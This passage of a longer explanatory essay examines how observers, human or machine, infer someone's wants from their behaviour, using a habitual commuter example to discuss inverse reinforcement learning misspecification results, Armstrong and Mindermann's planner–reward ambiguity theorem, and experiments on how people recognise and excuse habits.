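Evans and colleagues replaced random error with two specific causes of bad choices. The agents in their model may have false beliefs, and they may discount the future hyperbolically, meaning that a reward loses value quickly over the first short delay and more slowly after that. If a reward's value is divided by 1 plus the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so $100 today beats it. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days. Someone who discounts this way will plan to wait for the larger sum, then change their mind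 when the smaller sum becomes available.

In the paper's main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café along the shortest path, which passes a doughnut shop, and she ends up in the doughnut shop. A simple preference for either place doesn't explain her walk well. If she had wanted the café, she would have gone on to it, and if she had wanted a doughnut, she could have gone to a branch nearer to where she started. Her walk makes sense if she preferred the café, failed to foresee the temptation and gave in when she got close. Beth has the same tastes but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

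The model uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and noise fit the observed choices. Given three trips, two ending at the doughnut shop and one taking Beth's detour to the café, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café. A model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and could account for the detour only as noise.

The researchers then asked people to judge the same trips. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen the agent go to the café twice rated explanations of a further trip, and they rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. In another, 71 people who knew nothing about the agent wrote their own explanations. They more often mentioned a simple preference or a false belief, such as not knowing about the nearer branch. When 50 people saw the three trips, 54% said that the agent preferred the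 café. With a margin of error of 7 points, that result is compatible with an even split, so it is weak evidence that most people infer a preference for the café despite the doughnuts. But it counts against the idea that people simply assume that whatever someone chooses most often is what they like best.

The model does not include habit as a possible explanation. It assumes that agents work out the value of every step, even if they do so with false beliefs or a distorted view of the future. It also relies on variation in behaviour to tell explanations apart. Beth's detour is informative because nobody who wanted a doughnut would take it. The commuter makes no detours, and five identical trips give no way to tell whether the commuter likes the view or just wasn't paying attention.

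### Which mismatches are harmless

The commuter is one case in which a mismatch between a person and a model does damage. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mismatches do no harm. They assume that the person's policy does not change and that the observer, with unlimited data, knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation. The observer then finds a reward function that would produce this policy under the assumed model. The inference succeeds, in their weaker sense, if the inferred reward function and the true one have the same optimal policies.

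For an observer who uses the softmax, they prove that this happens if and only if the actions the person takes most often in every situation are the ones that are really best for them. Every action must also have a probability above zero, though they think most practical methods could drop this technical condition. How often the person takes the other actions doesn't matter, so the softmax can be quite wrong about how people err, as long as their most common choice is right.

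The theorem implies that the harm comes from outdated habits. Until the shortcut opened, the old route was the commuter's quickest way to work, so an observer who took his habit for a plan would have been right about which route was best for him. Once the shortcut opened, his most common action was no longer his best one, and the theorem rules out any guarantee that the observer would still be right.

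Under a stricter standard, the observer must get the person's whole ranking of policies right, including which of two bad ones is worse. Skalse and Abate prove that the softmax then tolerates a wrong value of β but no other kind of mismatch. Changing β made a great difference in the example because the observer had only a few days of evidence and two explanations to choose from. Suppose instead that the observer knows the commuter takes the old route on 99% of mornings, and can give the view any value. The observer would infer that the view is worth 7.6 minutes if β is 1, and 49 minutes if β is 0.1, because a less reliable person would need a much stronger preference to be so consistent. Either value of β leads the observer to rank the old route first, which is wrong because the commuter wants to save time.

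### How much damage a small mismatch does

No model of people will ever be exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct inferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The observer in their study picks the reward function that makes the observed actions most probable. They measure the mismatch between the person and the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to the probability the model gives it. The divergence is zero when the model matches the person exactly.

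The discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle. For any model and any set of observed actions, one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. This imaginary person deviates slightly from the model at exactly the actions the observer happened to record. The researchers consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice, which seems reasonable.

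Their encouraging theorem puts a limit on the average error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The number c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must follow a curve that bends downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. The assumption must hold for both the person and the model. If it does, halving the mismatch halves the limit on the error, so work on better models of people will be worthwhile.

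The researchers tested the prediction with simulated agents who misjudged the effects of their actions, cared too much about immediate rewards or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the observer's model from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitated players, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell, with no sudden failures. This result is reassuring about clumsy planning, but it has less bearing on habit, because the players were trying to reach the pad and had no old landing site to return to.

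A pure habit doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. If the commuter would take the old route whatever he wanted today, the probability of his action stays the same as the reward changes. Its curve is flat, so c is zero and the formula sets no limit on the error. The theorem also assumes that one reward function fits the data best under the true account of the person, but for this commuter they all fit equally well. The mismatch is also large. A model of someone who wants only to save time gives a 5% chance to the route he takes every morning, which makes the divergence about 3. The average gives most weight to the situations a person is in most often, which are the familiar places where habits operate.

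Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving strong log-concavity largely unexamined, assuming a single best-fitting reward, and measuring errors by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the person's preferences. Skalse and Abate's measure is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

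They prove that, by this measure, no continuous model, including the softmax, can guarantee a small error when the observed policy differs even slightly from the predicted one. For example, with β at 1, someone who takes the left of two roads 51% of the time appears to prefer it by 0.04 units. If they took it 49% of the time, they would appear to prefer the right road by the same amount. This small change in behaviour reverses the inferred preference, which the measure counts as the largest possible error. The measure ignores how weak the preference was, so the theorem sounds more alarming than the error would be in a choice between two almost equally good roads.

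Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for the rest of the model. If the observer is slightly wrong about how much the person discounts future rewards, or about what each action leads to, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. Two reward functions that far apart are almost unrelated. These are worst cases over all conceivable reward functions, so they don't show how often a realistic error would be that large. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a narrower set of possible rewards or a weaker measure might give better results.

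The disagreement between the two groups matters less for habits than it might seem. In Skalse and Abate's framework, a pure habit is a rule that gives the same policy whatever the person currently wants. The observer has to infer a reward function from that policy, but the true one could be either of two opposites. Since opposite reward functions are at a distance of 1, the inferred one must be at least 0.5 from one of them. No choice of planner can avoid this, because the behaviour is the same in both cases.

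### When irrational behaviour is informative

Other departures from rationality can help an observer who understands them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Each bias changed one part of the calculation that a perfect planner would make. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so they could not have checked inferences about it.

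In one test, a simulated driver had to merge into traffic, and an observer had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way with all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if the reward function gave enough weight to speed, and otherwise merged. An observer who knew the driver was short-sighted could use this difference, and learned about as much as from being told which two of the four functions included the right one. In a set of small random environments, all but one of the biases could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality, if the bias had the right strength and the observer modelled it correctly.

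When the observer instead treated a biased person as softmax-rational, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had kept its prior and ignored the behaviour. The same is true of the commuter who wants only to save time. The observer gave the truth a probability of 95% at the start of the week and less than one in 100,000 at the end. Chan and colleagues score inferences by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, so lower is better. On that scale, the observer's score rose from 0.05 to 11.7 over the week.

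They also found that an observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength usually did much better than one who assumed the softmax. This is encouraging for modelling habits, whose strength is hard to measure. But habit was not among the biases they tested, and unlike a short-sighted driver's behaviour, purely habitual behaviour does not change when the person's wants do. An observer who recognised the commuter's habit would avoid the false conclusion about the view, but would learn nothing about how much he now wants to save time.

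### What a habit preserves from the past

A habit may still be evidence of the wants that formed it. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, makes a version of this argument about people who explain their own behaviour. Someone who rationalises acts from habit, instinct or a social norm, and afterwards credits themselves with beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible. Cushman accepts that this explanation is a fiction but argues that it is useful. Habits, instincts and norms contain information that the person may never have put into words, and rationalising turns it into beliefs and desires that they can use in later reasoning. If he is right, someone who treats a habit as a plan can be wrong about its cause and still learn something true.

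Critics have questioned how often this happens. Some doubt that he identified any habits suitable for rationalising. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) accepts that rationalising might reach otherwise unavailable intuitions, but disputes his claim that it is mostly right on average. It argues that the benefits depend on the domain, and that rationalising is unlikely to help in many important ones.

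How much we can learn from the commuter's habit about his preferences depends on which roads were available when he formed it. Suppose that when he first moved to the area he could have driven through an industrial estate in 8 minutes, but considered both roads and chose the one that took 10. That choice is evidence that he liked something about the slower road. With the same two explanations and β at 1, it raises the probability that he enjoys the view from 5% to about 30%. If the only alternative at the time took 13 minutes, he would have chosen the 10-minute road whether or not he enjoyed the view, and the probability stays at about 5%. Either way, we cannot infer from his habit how he would weigh the view against the new shortcut, because the shortcut didn't exist when he formed the habit.

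An observer can therefore learn from a habit by running the planner on the period when it formed, with the options and beliefs the person had then, and treating the later years of repetition as little or no further evidence. This works only if reward, and not repetition alone, shaped the habit, and if the person still wants the same thing. Maya still wants to be where her colleagues are. An observer who concludes from her left turn that she wants to be at the old office is right that a want lies behind the habit but wrong about what she wants, because her colleagues have left that building.

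## Why behaviour alone cannot separate habit from preference

The observer who watched the commuter all week considered only explanations in which the commuter plans his route. Also considering habit helps on some mornings, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of observed behaviour can by itself separate habit from preference.

### Any wants can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a planner and a reward function, and count biases and habits as part of the planner. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then

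p(R) = π

The observer sees π and has to infer both p and R from it. The observer is assumed to know what the person would do in every possible situation, so a shortage of data isn't the problem.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces this policy whatever reward function it receives. The commuter may want to save time, or enjoy the view, or hate his job so much that he hopes to be late. For each of these wants, there is a planner that sends him down the old route every morning, so his choice of route alone cannot show which one he has.

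Researchers already knew that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour even when the planner is known. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as whether every reward is doubled, and the rest disappears if the observer can watch a perfect planner in enough different surroundings. More observation does not remove the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because their observer already knows how the person behaves in all surroundings. They also use a result by Everitt and colleagues to work out how much regret a machine acting on the person's behalf could have, where regret is the reward it loses by not acting in the best way. Whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits all the evidence gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

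The same choice between planner and reward function comes up in ordinary research. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences from a series of choices. Both fields arrive at the softmax, but economists assume that people always make the best choice and that their behaviour looks random only because they know things the researcher can't see. If the commuter took the shortcut one morning in twenty, an economist would suppose that he had a reason that day, such as a traffic report. Most inverse-planning models would treat either that morning or the other nineteen as error, depending on what he wants. Both accounts give the same probabilities, so his driving can't show which is right.

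### Three explanations that always fit

Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy at all. They call these pairs degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function | What the commuter is like |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows one fixed policy whatever the reward function | 0 for every action | He drives the old route and wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does |
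| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He dislikes everything he does and always chooses the worst |

The indifferent planner describes a pure habit. Because it ignores rewards, it fits the commuter's behaviour equally well whether he wants to save time or wants nothing. If he wants to save time but drives the old way without thinking, the true account of him combines that wish with the indifferent planner.

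The greedy pair describes someone who always does what he most wants. People reason much the same way when they say that a man who keeps driving the slow road must like it, though few would accept this description of everyone. Economists use a more careful version called revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this an acceptable approximation in many cases, but point out that someone who fails to reach a goal may not have wanted to fail.

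The anti-greedy pair is absurd, yet nothing in the commuter's driving counts against it. All three pairs predict the same action in every situation.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of it.

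For any pair that fits the commuter, one more short instruction, to run the planner on the reward function, produces his policy. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair adds only a few short instructions to the policy, such as "ignore the reward" or "score 1 for doing this", so these pairs are among the simplest that fit.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in any sensible account of the commuter, and also reverse how the planner responds to rewards, the predicted behaviour stays the same. In the new account, he wants to waste time but plans very badly for that goal. The program that describes him this way is only slightly longer than the original.

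The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account of the commuter is the single character 0 and every other account takes thousands of pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations that build the degenerate pairs are short. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, since reversing a sign or finding the highest score takes a line or two. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so the result depends on theirs.

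Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the account most people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for various goods. A full account of a person would have to include how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that separating wants from biases takes information that the policy doesn't contain.

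This part of the argument is weaker, because the policy already includes the effects of every bias and so is complex too. If people's behaviour comes from a planner working on a reward function, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain both, and the sensible pair would then be at least as simple as the degenerate ones. The same argument would also seem to count against using simplicity in physics, since a law that merely listed everything that ever happens would fit all the data. Yet physicists still find simplicity a good guide to better laws.

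However, the objection doesn't justify choosing the simplest explanation, because whichever program is shortest, reversing the signs still gives a pair of nearly equal complexity. The comparison with physics is also limited. A physicist can be satisfied with any laws that predict correctly, including what would happen under other conditions, but an observer who wants to help the commuter also has to know which part of the program describes what the commuter wants.

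Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures of simplicity that count a program's running time as well as its length, and found that the degenerate pairs still scored well. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function would not exclude them either, because each pair has at least one very simple part.

The observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the problem to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The theorem also applies to human observers, yet people routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions of this kind.

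### A foggy morning

An observer who makes a few such assumptions can learn a good deal. Suppose a third explanation is that the commuter wants only to save time but repeats his old route with probability 0.95. The table gives the probability that he takes the old route under each explanation, including on a morning when fog hides the view.

| Explanation | Clear morning | Foggy morning |
|---|---|---|
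| He plans, and wants only to save time | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| He plans, and also enjoys the view | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| He wants only to save time, but drives by habit | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Clear mornings hardly distinguish habit from love of the view. On a clear morning, the driver would take the old route with probability 0.95 out of habit and 0.88 for the view, so five such trips favour habit by (0.95 / 0.88)⁵, or about 1.5 to 1. Even this small advantage depends on the view being worth 5 minutes of driving to him. If it were worth 6, he would take the old route for the view on 95% of clear mornings too, and the trips would favour neither explanation.

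Someone who takes the slower road for the view has no reason to take it in fog. If the commuter takes it anyway, that morning favours habit by 0.95 / 0.05, or about 20 to 1. An observer who initially gave each explanation a 5% probability would put habit at 59% after the five clear mornings and 97% after the foggy one. About 40 clear mornings would provide as much evidence as the foggy one.

*Agents and Devices* (2018) makes a similar comparison for any physical system. It finds the goal that best explains the system's behaviour and, separately, the mechanical rule that best predicts its responses to inputs. It then uses the two likelihoods to calculate the probability that the system is an agent pursuing goals rather than a device. The paper leaves open how closely this probability would match people's judgements.

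None of this contradicts the theorem, because the observer compared only a few explanations. Suppose the commuter does plan his route, but likes doing the same thing every morning, so that keeping to his usual road is worth 6 minutes of driving to him. The softmax then gives the old route a probability of 0.95 in any weather. This preference explains his choice on the foggy morning exactly as well as habit does, and watching him in other weather won't show which explanation is right. The observer might reasonably think that few people care so much about sameness, but that is a belief about what people are likely to want, so it is one of the normative assumptions that the observer can't get from behaviour.

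### Evidence that helps

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside the decision process might help. In their example, a poker player with a strong hand stays in the game. She may want to win and think, based on her cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. These opposite wants lead to the same action. If she were a computer program, someone could check whether it used the odds or the opponent's manner. This would work only if the program's labels were accurate, and a human brain has no labels.

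Response times give some indirect evidence about the process behind a choice, because people with time to think can overrule a habit, as in Hardwick's key-pressing experiment. A passenger could try something similar by mentioning the shortcut just before the junction. The commuter will probably take the shortcut if he has been driving without thinking, but the reminder should make no difference if he likes the view or likes taking the same route.

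A driver's learning history can help separate habit from preference, because habits need repetition, whereas someone can enjoy a view on the first morning. Suppose drivers who moved to the area last month take the shortcut as soon as it opens, while those who have used the old road for years do not. This would favour habit as the explanation, unless the people who love the view from the old road are also the ones who stay in the area longest.

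Changes of context can reveal wants as well as habits. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, in one class of problems, an observer can recover a reward function, up to an added constant, from two agents who want the same things but discount the future at different rates. The proof assumes that both agents plan optimally, so it can't establish whether someone is planning at all. An unfamiliar city can help show whether the commuter is planning, because he has no usual road there. If he loves views, he should look for a scenic route. If he likes sameness, he should choose a route on the first day and deliberately keep to it from the second, whereas a habit would take longer to form.

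He could also say that he keeps forgetting about the shortcut, which most people would count, usually rightly, as strong evidence of habit. But speaking is also behaviour, and some planner would make him say this whatever he wanted. An observer can learn from his answer only by assuming that people generally know what they want and say so truthfully. Armstrong and Mindermann mention evidence that people's reports of their own values depend on the order of the questions. Someone acting from habit may also invent a reason afterwards, as Cushman described.

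A sceptic could still explain all this evidence as preference, by treating hesitations and remarks as further actions in a larger policy, to which the theorem also applies. For instance, the commuter might prefer roads he has driven hundreds of times, and that preference would develop exactly as a habit does. But each new piece of evidence makes such preferences more contrived, so an observer with ordinary beliefs about what people want can reject them more confidently.

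### Planners learned from known goals

An observer who knows what someone wants on some occasions can work out how that person plans, then use that knowledge on other occasions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations, and that the observer knows the person's rewards in some of them.

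The researchers simulated 12 demonstrators moving around small mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly, and five others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or tempted by nearby rewards in one of two ways. The other six were noisy versions of these, which chose actions by the softmax. The researchers trained a neural network to predict each demonstrator's behaviour, using 7,000 mazes with known rewards. They then held the network fixed and, in 1,000 other mazes, adjusted the rewards until its predictions matched the demonstrator's behaviour.

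An inference's score is the fraction of the maximum possible true reward that an agent earns by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards. The table gives the average scores.

| How the observer obtained a planner | Six without noise | Six with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned it from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
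| Assumed softmax rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Assumed optimal planning | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assumed optimal planning and replaced the network with an exact calculation | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit was small compared with the loss from using a network that only approximates planning. For the perfect demonstrator, the exact calculation earned 98.1% and the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%. Their conclusion holds for the demonstrators without noise, but with noise the exact calculation did far worse than the learned planner because it relied on a false assumption.

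They also tried learning the planner and the rewards together without starting from an optimal planner. This earned only 2.6% of the possible reward but predicted behaviour better. When they moved the walls but kept the rewards, it correctly predicted 72% of the perfect demonstrator's actions, compared with 62% for the planner learned from known rewards. This illustrates the theorem, since a system can predict someone's actions well after learning almost nothing about what they want.

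Good predictions are enough for someone who only wants to know which road will be busy on Monday. Knowing what people want matters more when circumstances are new, as with the navigation app in an unfamiliar city. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which had taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data revealed little about the effects of a lower tax. Economists estimated what car owners wanted and used those estimates to calculate how owners would respond. If some owners replace their cars every few years out of habit, this method will count the habit as a preference, and the forecast may be wrong.

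Shah and colleagues simulated demonstrators with biases but no habits. Their assumption that people plan in the same way in similar situations is also doubtful for habits, because a person can act by habit at one junction and not at the next. The researchers call this assumption strong and expect people to have different biases in different tasks.

Later work shows that behaviour may not reveal a person's reward function even when the planner is known. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) sets out how much remains unknown about the reward function under each of the planners that researchers most often assume. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough to work out what would be best for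 people who discount the future hyperbolically, as the smoker or the doughnut eater might.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid modelling the planner by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples in which the rewards are known. They report near-perfect results on Shah and colleagues' test, and prove that with enough data the method makes the best inferences that the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that the people in the training data behave in the same way as the people the network is later used on. The network could learn to recognise an outdated habit if the training data included enough people who had that habit and whose wants were known. But if those people behaved the same way while wanting different things, the network could only estimate how common each want was among them.

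## Whether people expect habits in others

In the commuter example, an observer who considered habit as an explanation could avoid concluding that the commuter loved the view. It is less clear whether real observers consider habit. People often talk about habits and could explain sensibly what a habit is, but a person can know a theory without using it. Gershman and colleagues give the analogy of physicists, who understand quantum mechanics but presumably don't rely on it to deal with everyday objects. In most of their experiments, they therefore avoided the word "habit" and tested whether the idea still influenced people's predictions, explanations and judgments of blame.

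### A shortcut on the way home

In their map experiment, few participants expected the commuter to ignore the new shortcut, but those who had watched eight trips by the old route were more likely to expect this than those who had watched two. The difference is statistically reliable, and we would expect it if participants believed that people form habits.

The researchers point out that other beliefs would also predict this result. Someone who has watched eight trips has more reason to think the commuter prefers that route or has grown attached to it. Participants had also guessed his route before each trip and then seen it on the map, so by the last trip some may just have repeated their usual answer.

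The researchers then showed everyone that he had ignored the shortcut and asked why. Habit came up in 43% of the answers after two trips and 57% after eight. The researchers counted an answer as mentioning habit if it contained a word or phrase such as "routine", "autopilot", "always" or "familiar". This is generous, since "he always goes that way" may describe a preference.

Few people predicted the old route, but about half could explain it by habit afterwards. Bayes' rule allows both, because a habit that seems unlikely beforehand can become the likely explanation once the commuter takes the old route. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the commuter is acting by habit, and that he would take the old route with probability 0.95 if he were and 0.05 if he were planning. The observer then gives the old route a probability of 0.14, close to the average of about 0.15 that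 participants gave after eight trips. Once the commuter takes it, the probability of habit rises to 0.095 / 0.14, or about 68%. By the same calculation, an errand at the old office became likely after Maya's left turn.

A second group of 51 people read about Bob, who had just moved to a new town. They read that Bob might miss the shortcut if he had formed a habit, and that the habit's strength might change with the number of trips. They judged how likely he was to take the shortcut after 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 100 days of commuting. On average, they gave the old route a probability of about 0.3 after 5 days and still less than 0.5 after 20, and their estimates levelled off at around 0.5. Within each person's answers, the rank correlation between the number of days and this estimate averaged 0.57, where 1 would mean that the estimate rose at every step. The wording of the question made the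 expected direction of the answers nearly obvious, so the low estimates are more informative than the rise.

The researchers then asked 33 new participants the same question without the word "habit". The average correlation fell to 0.06, which is not distinguishable from zero and is reliably lower than when the question mentioned habit. A sample of 33 could miss a weak effect. Still, the result suggests that people have the concept of habit but don't readily apply it to someone choosing a route. The researchers speculate that navigation problems make people think of planning.

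### A door knob that sticks

Their other experiments concern a man who has just started a new job. He knows that his office door opens if he turns the knob clockwise and jams if he turns it anticlockwise. The researchers varied which way the knobs turn in his home. Participants predicted which way he would turn the office knob, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise), with 50 meaning unsure. The table gives their average predictions.

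| What participants knew about the moment | Knobs at home turn clockwise | Knobs at home turn anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 83 | 41 |
| He was late and turned the knob at once | 85 | 33 |
| He was early and hesitated first | 84 | 64 |

A planner who remembered the warning would turn the knob clockwise regardless of habit. But participants thought a man with the opposite habit was slightly more likely to jam the door than not, though the average of 41 is only just distinguishable from 50. They thought he was considerably more likely to jam it if he was in a hurry, and expected him to get it right if he hesitated. Haste made no difference to their predictions when his knobs at home turned clockwise, which makes sense because habit and plan then lead to the same action.

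In another version, the man either had no distracting thoughts or was thinking hard about a meeting with his boss. Distraction lowered the average prediction from 67 to 54, and the effect was larger when the knobs at home turned the wrong way. People's expectations resemble actual behaviour, since psychologists have found that people rely more on habit when they are short of time or attention.

Gershman and colleagues offer several reasons why participants expected habit at a door but not on a drive home. People may have firmer beliefs about habits in small everyday movements, or may think a habit can override a plan more easily when the action is short. The procedure may also have drawn attention to habit. This last reason seems important, because each participant read both versions of the story, and the direction of the knobs at home was an odd detail to include unless it mattered.

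The predictions also have an explanation that doesn't involve habits. A man who has forgotten which way the door jams would reasonably turn the knob the way that works at home, and he is more likely to forget the warning when he is in a hurry or thinking about a meeting. An observer who reasons this way is still doing inverse planning, but explains the action partly by a mistaken belief. An experimenter could test this by having the man repeat the warning aloud as he reaches for the door. If participants still expected him to turn the knob the wrong way, they could hardly be attributing the mistake to forgetfulness.

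Another 41 people learned that he had turned the knob anticlockwise and chose one of three explanations. When the knobs at home turned that way too, 32 said he was used to it, 8 called it an accident and one said he wanted to trap his co-worker. When the knobs at home turned clockwise, 27 called it an accident, 5 said he meant to trap his co-worker, and 9 still said he was used to it, which contradicted the story. People are evidently willing to choose habit as an explanation when an experimenter offers it.

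### Blame for habitual acts

In the story, the wrong turn traps a co-worker in the office all day. Gershman and colleagues had two opposing ideas about how people would judge this wrong turn. Punishment can change a habit, so blaming people for their habits could be useful. But people tend to excuse what someone can't control, and a habit may seem beyond control.

The results favour the second idea. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants blamed the man 69 on average when the knobs at home turned clockwise, and 48 when they turned anticlockwise, which gave him an excuse. (The paper lists 37 people making predictions in this experiment and 43 assigning blame, but its statistics imply the reverse.) In the later versions, the difference was only 7 points when the story varied his haste and 10 when it varied his distraction. Participants therefore treated habit as only a partial excuse. Many also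 thought the company should have made sure its doors worked.

In another experiment, 40 people first chose an explanation for what the man did and then assigned blame. Those who thought he had acted deliberately blamed him most, followed by those who chose an accident and then those who chose habit. The researchers suggest that it makes sense to discourage carelessness because accidents almost never do any good, whereas people have habits because those habits used to work. They also suggest that an accident seems easier to prevent because nothing was pushing the man toward the wrong action.

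His haste strongly affected predictions but not blame. The researchers think that participants who already knew he had turned the knob the wrong way took the mistake as a sign of habit, however long he had hesitated. That can't explain why distraction lowered blame from 49 to 39, because those participants also knew what he had done. Distraction reduced blame by about as much when he had no contrary habit, so people probably treat it as an excuse in its own right.

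Anglo-American law is stricter about habitual acts than these participants were. Gershman and colleagues report that, insofar as the law has a settled approach, it treats such acts as voluntary and holds people fully liable for the harm that results. Philosophers disagree about whether to hold people responsible for what they do by habit.

### Strangers who seem to follow a script

Ullman and Bass (2024), in *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, asked how often people think others are acting automatically in ordinary life. Their survey contrasted acting automatically, which means going through the motions according to an internal script, with acting reflectively, which means thinking about what one is doing and responding flexibly. The 2,962 American respondents recalled their interactions over the past week, including calls and online exchanges, and estimated the percentage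 in which the other person had seemed to act automatically.

The average answer was 44.5%. The paper's 95% confidence interval, 44.7% to 46.3%, doesn't contain that average, so at least one of the figures must be wrong, but the discrepancy is too small to matter here. Answers clustered around 30% and 70%, so the average isn't typical. Age, sex, education, income and profession did not explain which cluster a person fell into. People who reported more interactions gave slightly lower percentages (correlation −0.07).

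About 1,500 people added an example. At least 35% of the examples involved customer service, such as a shopkeeper who greets everyone the same way and asks whether they want a receipt. Others described doctors, managers, parents and friends. One woman wrote that her husband makes a series of attentive noises while he looks at his phone.

The average is similar to the 43% of activities that counted as habits in Wood and colleagues' diary study. This is only weak evidence that people judge the amount of habit around them well, because the diaries recorded what students did themselves, whereas the survey recorded respondents' impressions of other people, from memory and only during interactions. Ullman and Bass stress that one can't tell from the survey whether anyone was really acting automatically, and that people probably forget many of their most routine exchanges.

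In a second study, 1,566 people each watched 30 of 90 short YouTube clips, which included advertisements, cooking videos, news, talks and acted scenes. Each person rated the speakers on one quality, either how automatic, informative, engaging, convincing or likeable they seemed. To measure agreement, the researchers randomly split the raters in half and correlated the two halves' average ratings of each clip. Over 1,000 splits, the correlation for automaticity averaged 0.94. People took under six seconds to rate automaticity after a clip ended, about as long as for the other qualities. Automaticity ratings were related only to informativeness ratings, with a correlation of 0.45, so a speaker can seem both automatic and likeable.

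Individual ratings agreed much less closely than the averages, which correlated at 0.94. About 103 people rated each clip for automaticity, so each half had about 50. By the standard formula for such averages, a correlation of 0.94 between groups of that size implies that only about a quarter of the variation in individual ratings came from the clips. The rest came from differences between viewers and from chance. Something in the clips clearly makes a speaker seem automatic, but two people watching the same clip could easily disagree about whether the speaker does.

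Both studies measure perceived automaticity, and nobody checked what the speakers were thinking. An actor reciting lines is following a script with full attention, and a well-rehearsed presenter may seem to be thinking aloud. The survey's definition also combines habits with scripts. Ullman and Bass accept that fastening a seat belt, wishing a customer a nice day and delivering a polished lecture may be different cases. Most of their examples are closer to the café script than to Maya's left turn, so they are better evidence that people notice scripts than that people notice habits.

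### Scripts and theory of mind

Ullman and Bass argue that if someone is only following a script, there are no goals or beliefs behind the words for an observer to infer. They make three proposals about how people might reason in such cases.

One possibility is that theory of mind handles everything people do, including their automatic behavior. An observer would first decide whether something is a person or an object, then apply the same kind of reasoning to every person. Theory of mind would then have to cover more than beliefs and desires.

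Observers may also draw on their own scripts. Some psychologists think people work out what others want by simulating the decision in their own minds. Similarly, someone who has ordered coffee hundreds of times could predict the barista's next question by running through the familiar exchange.

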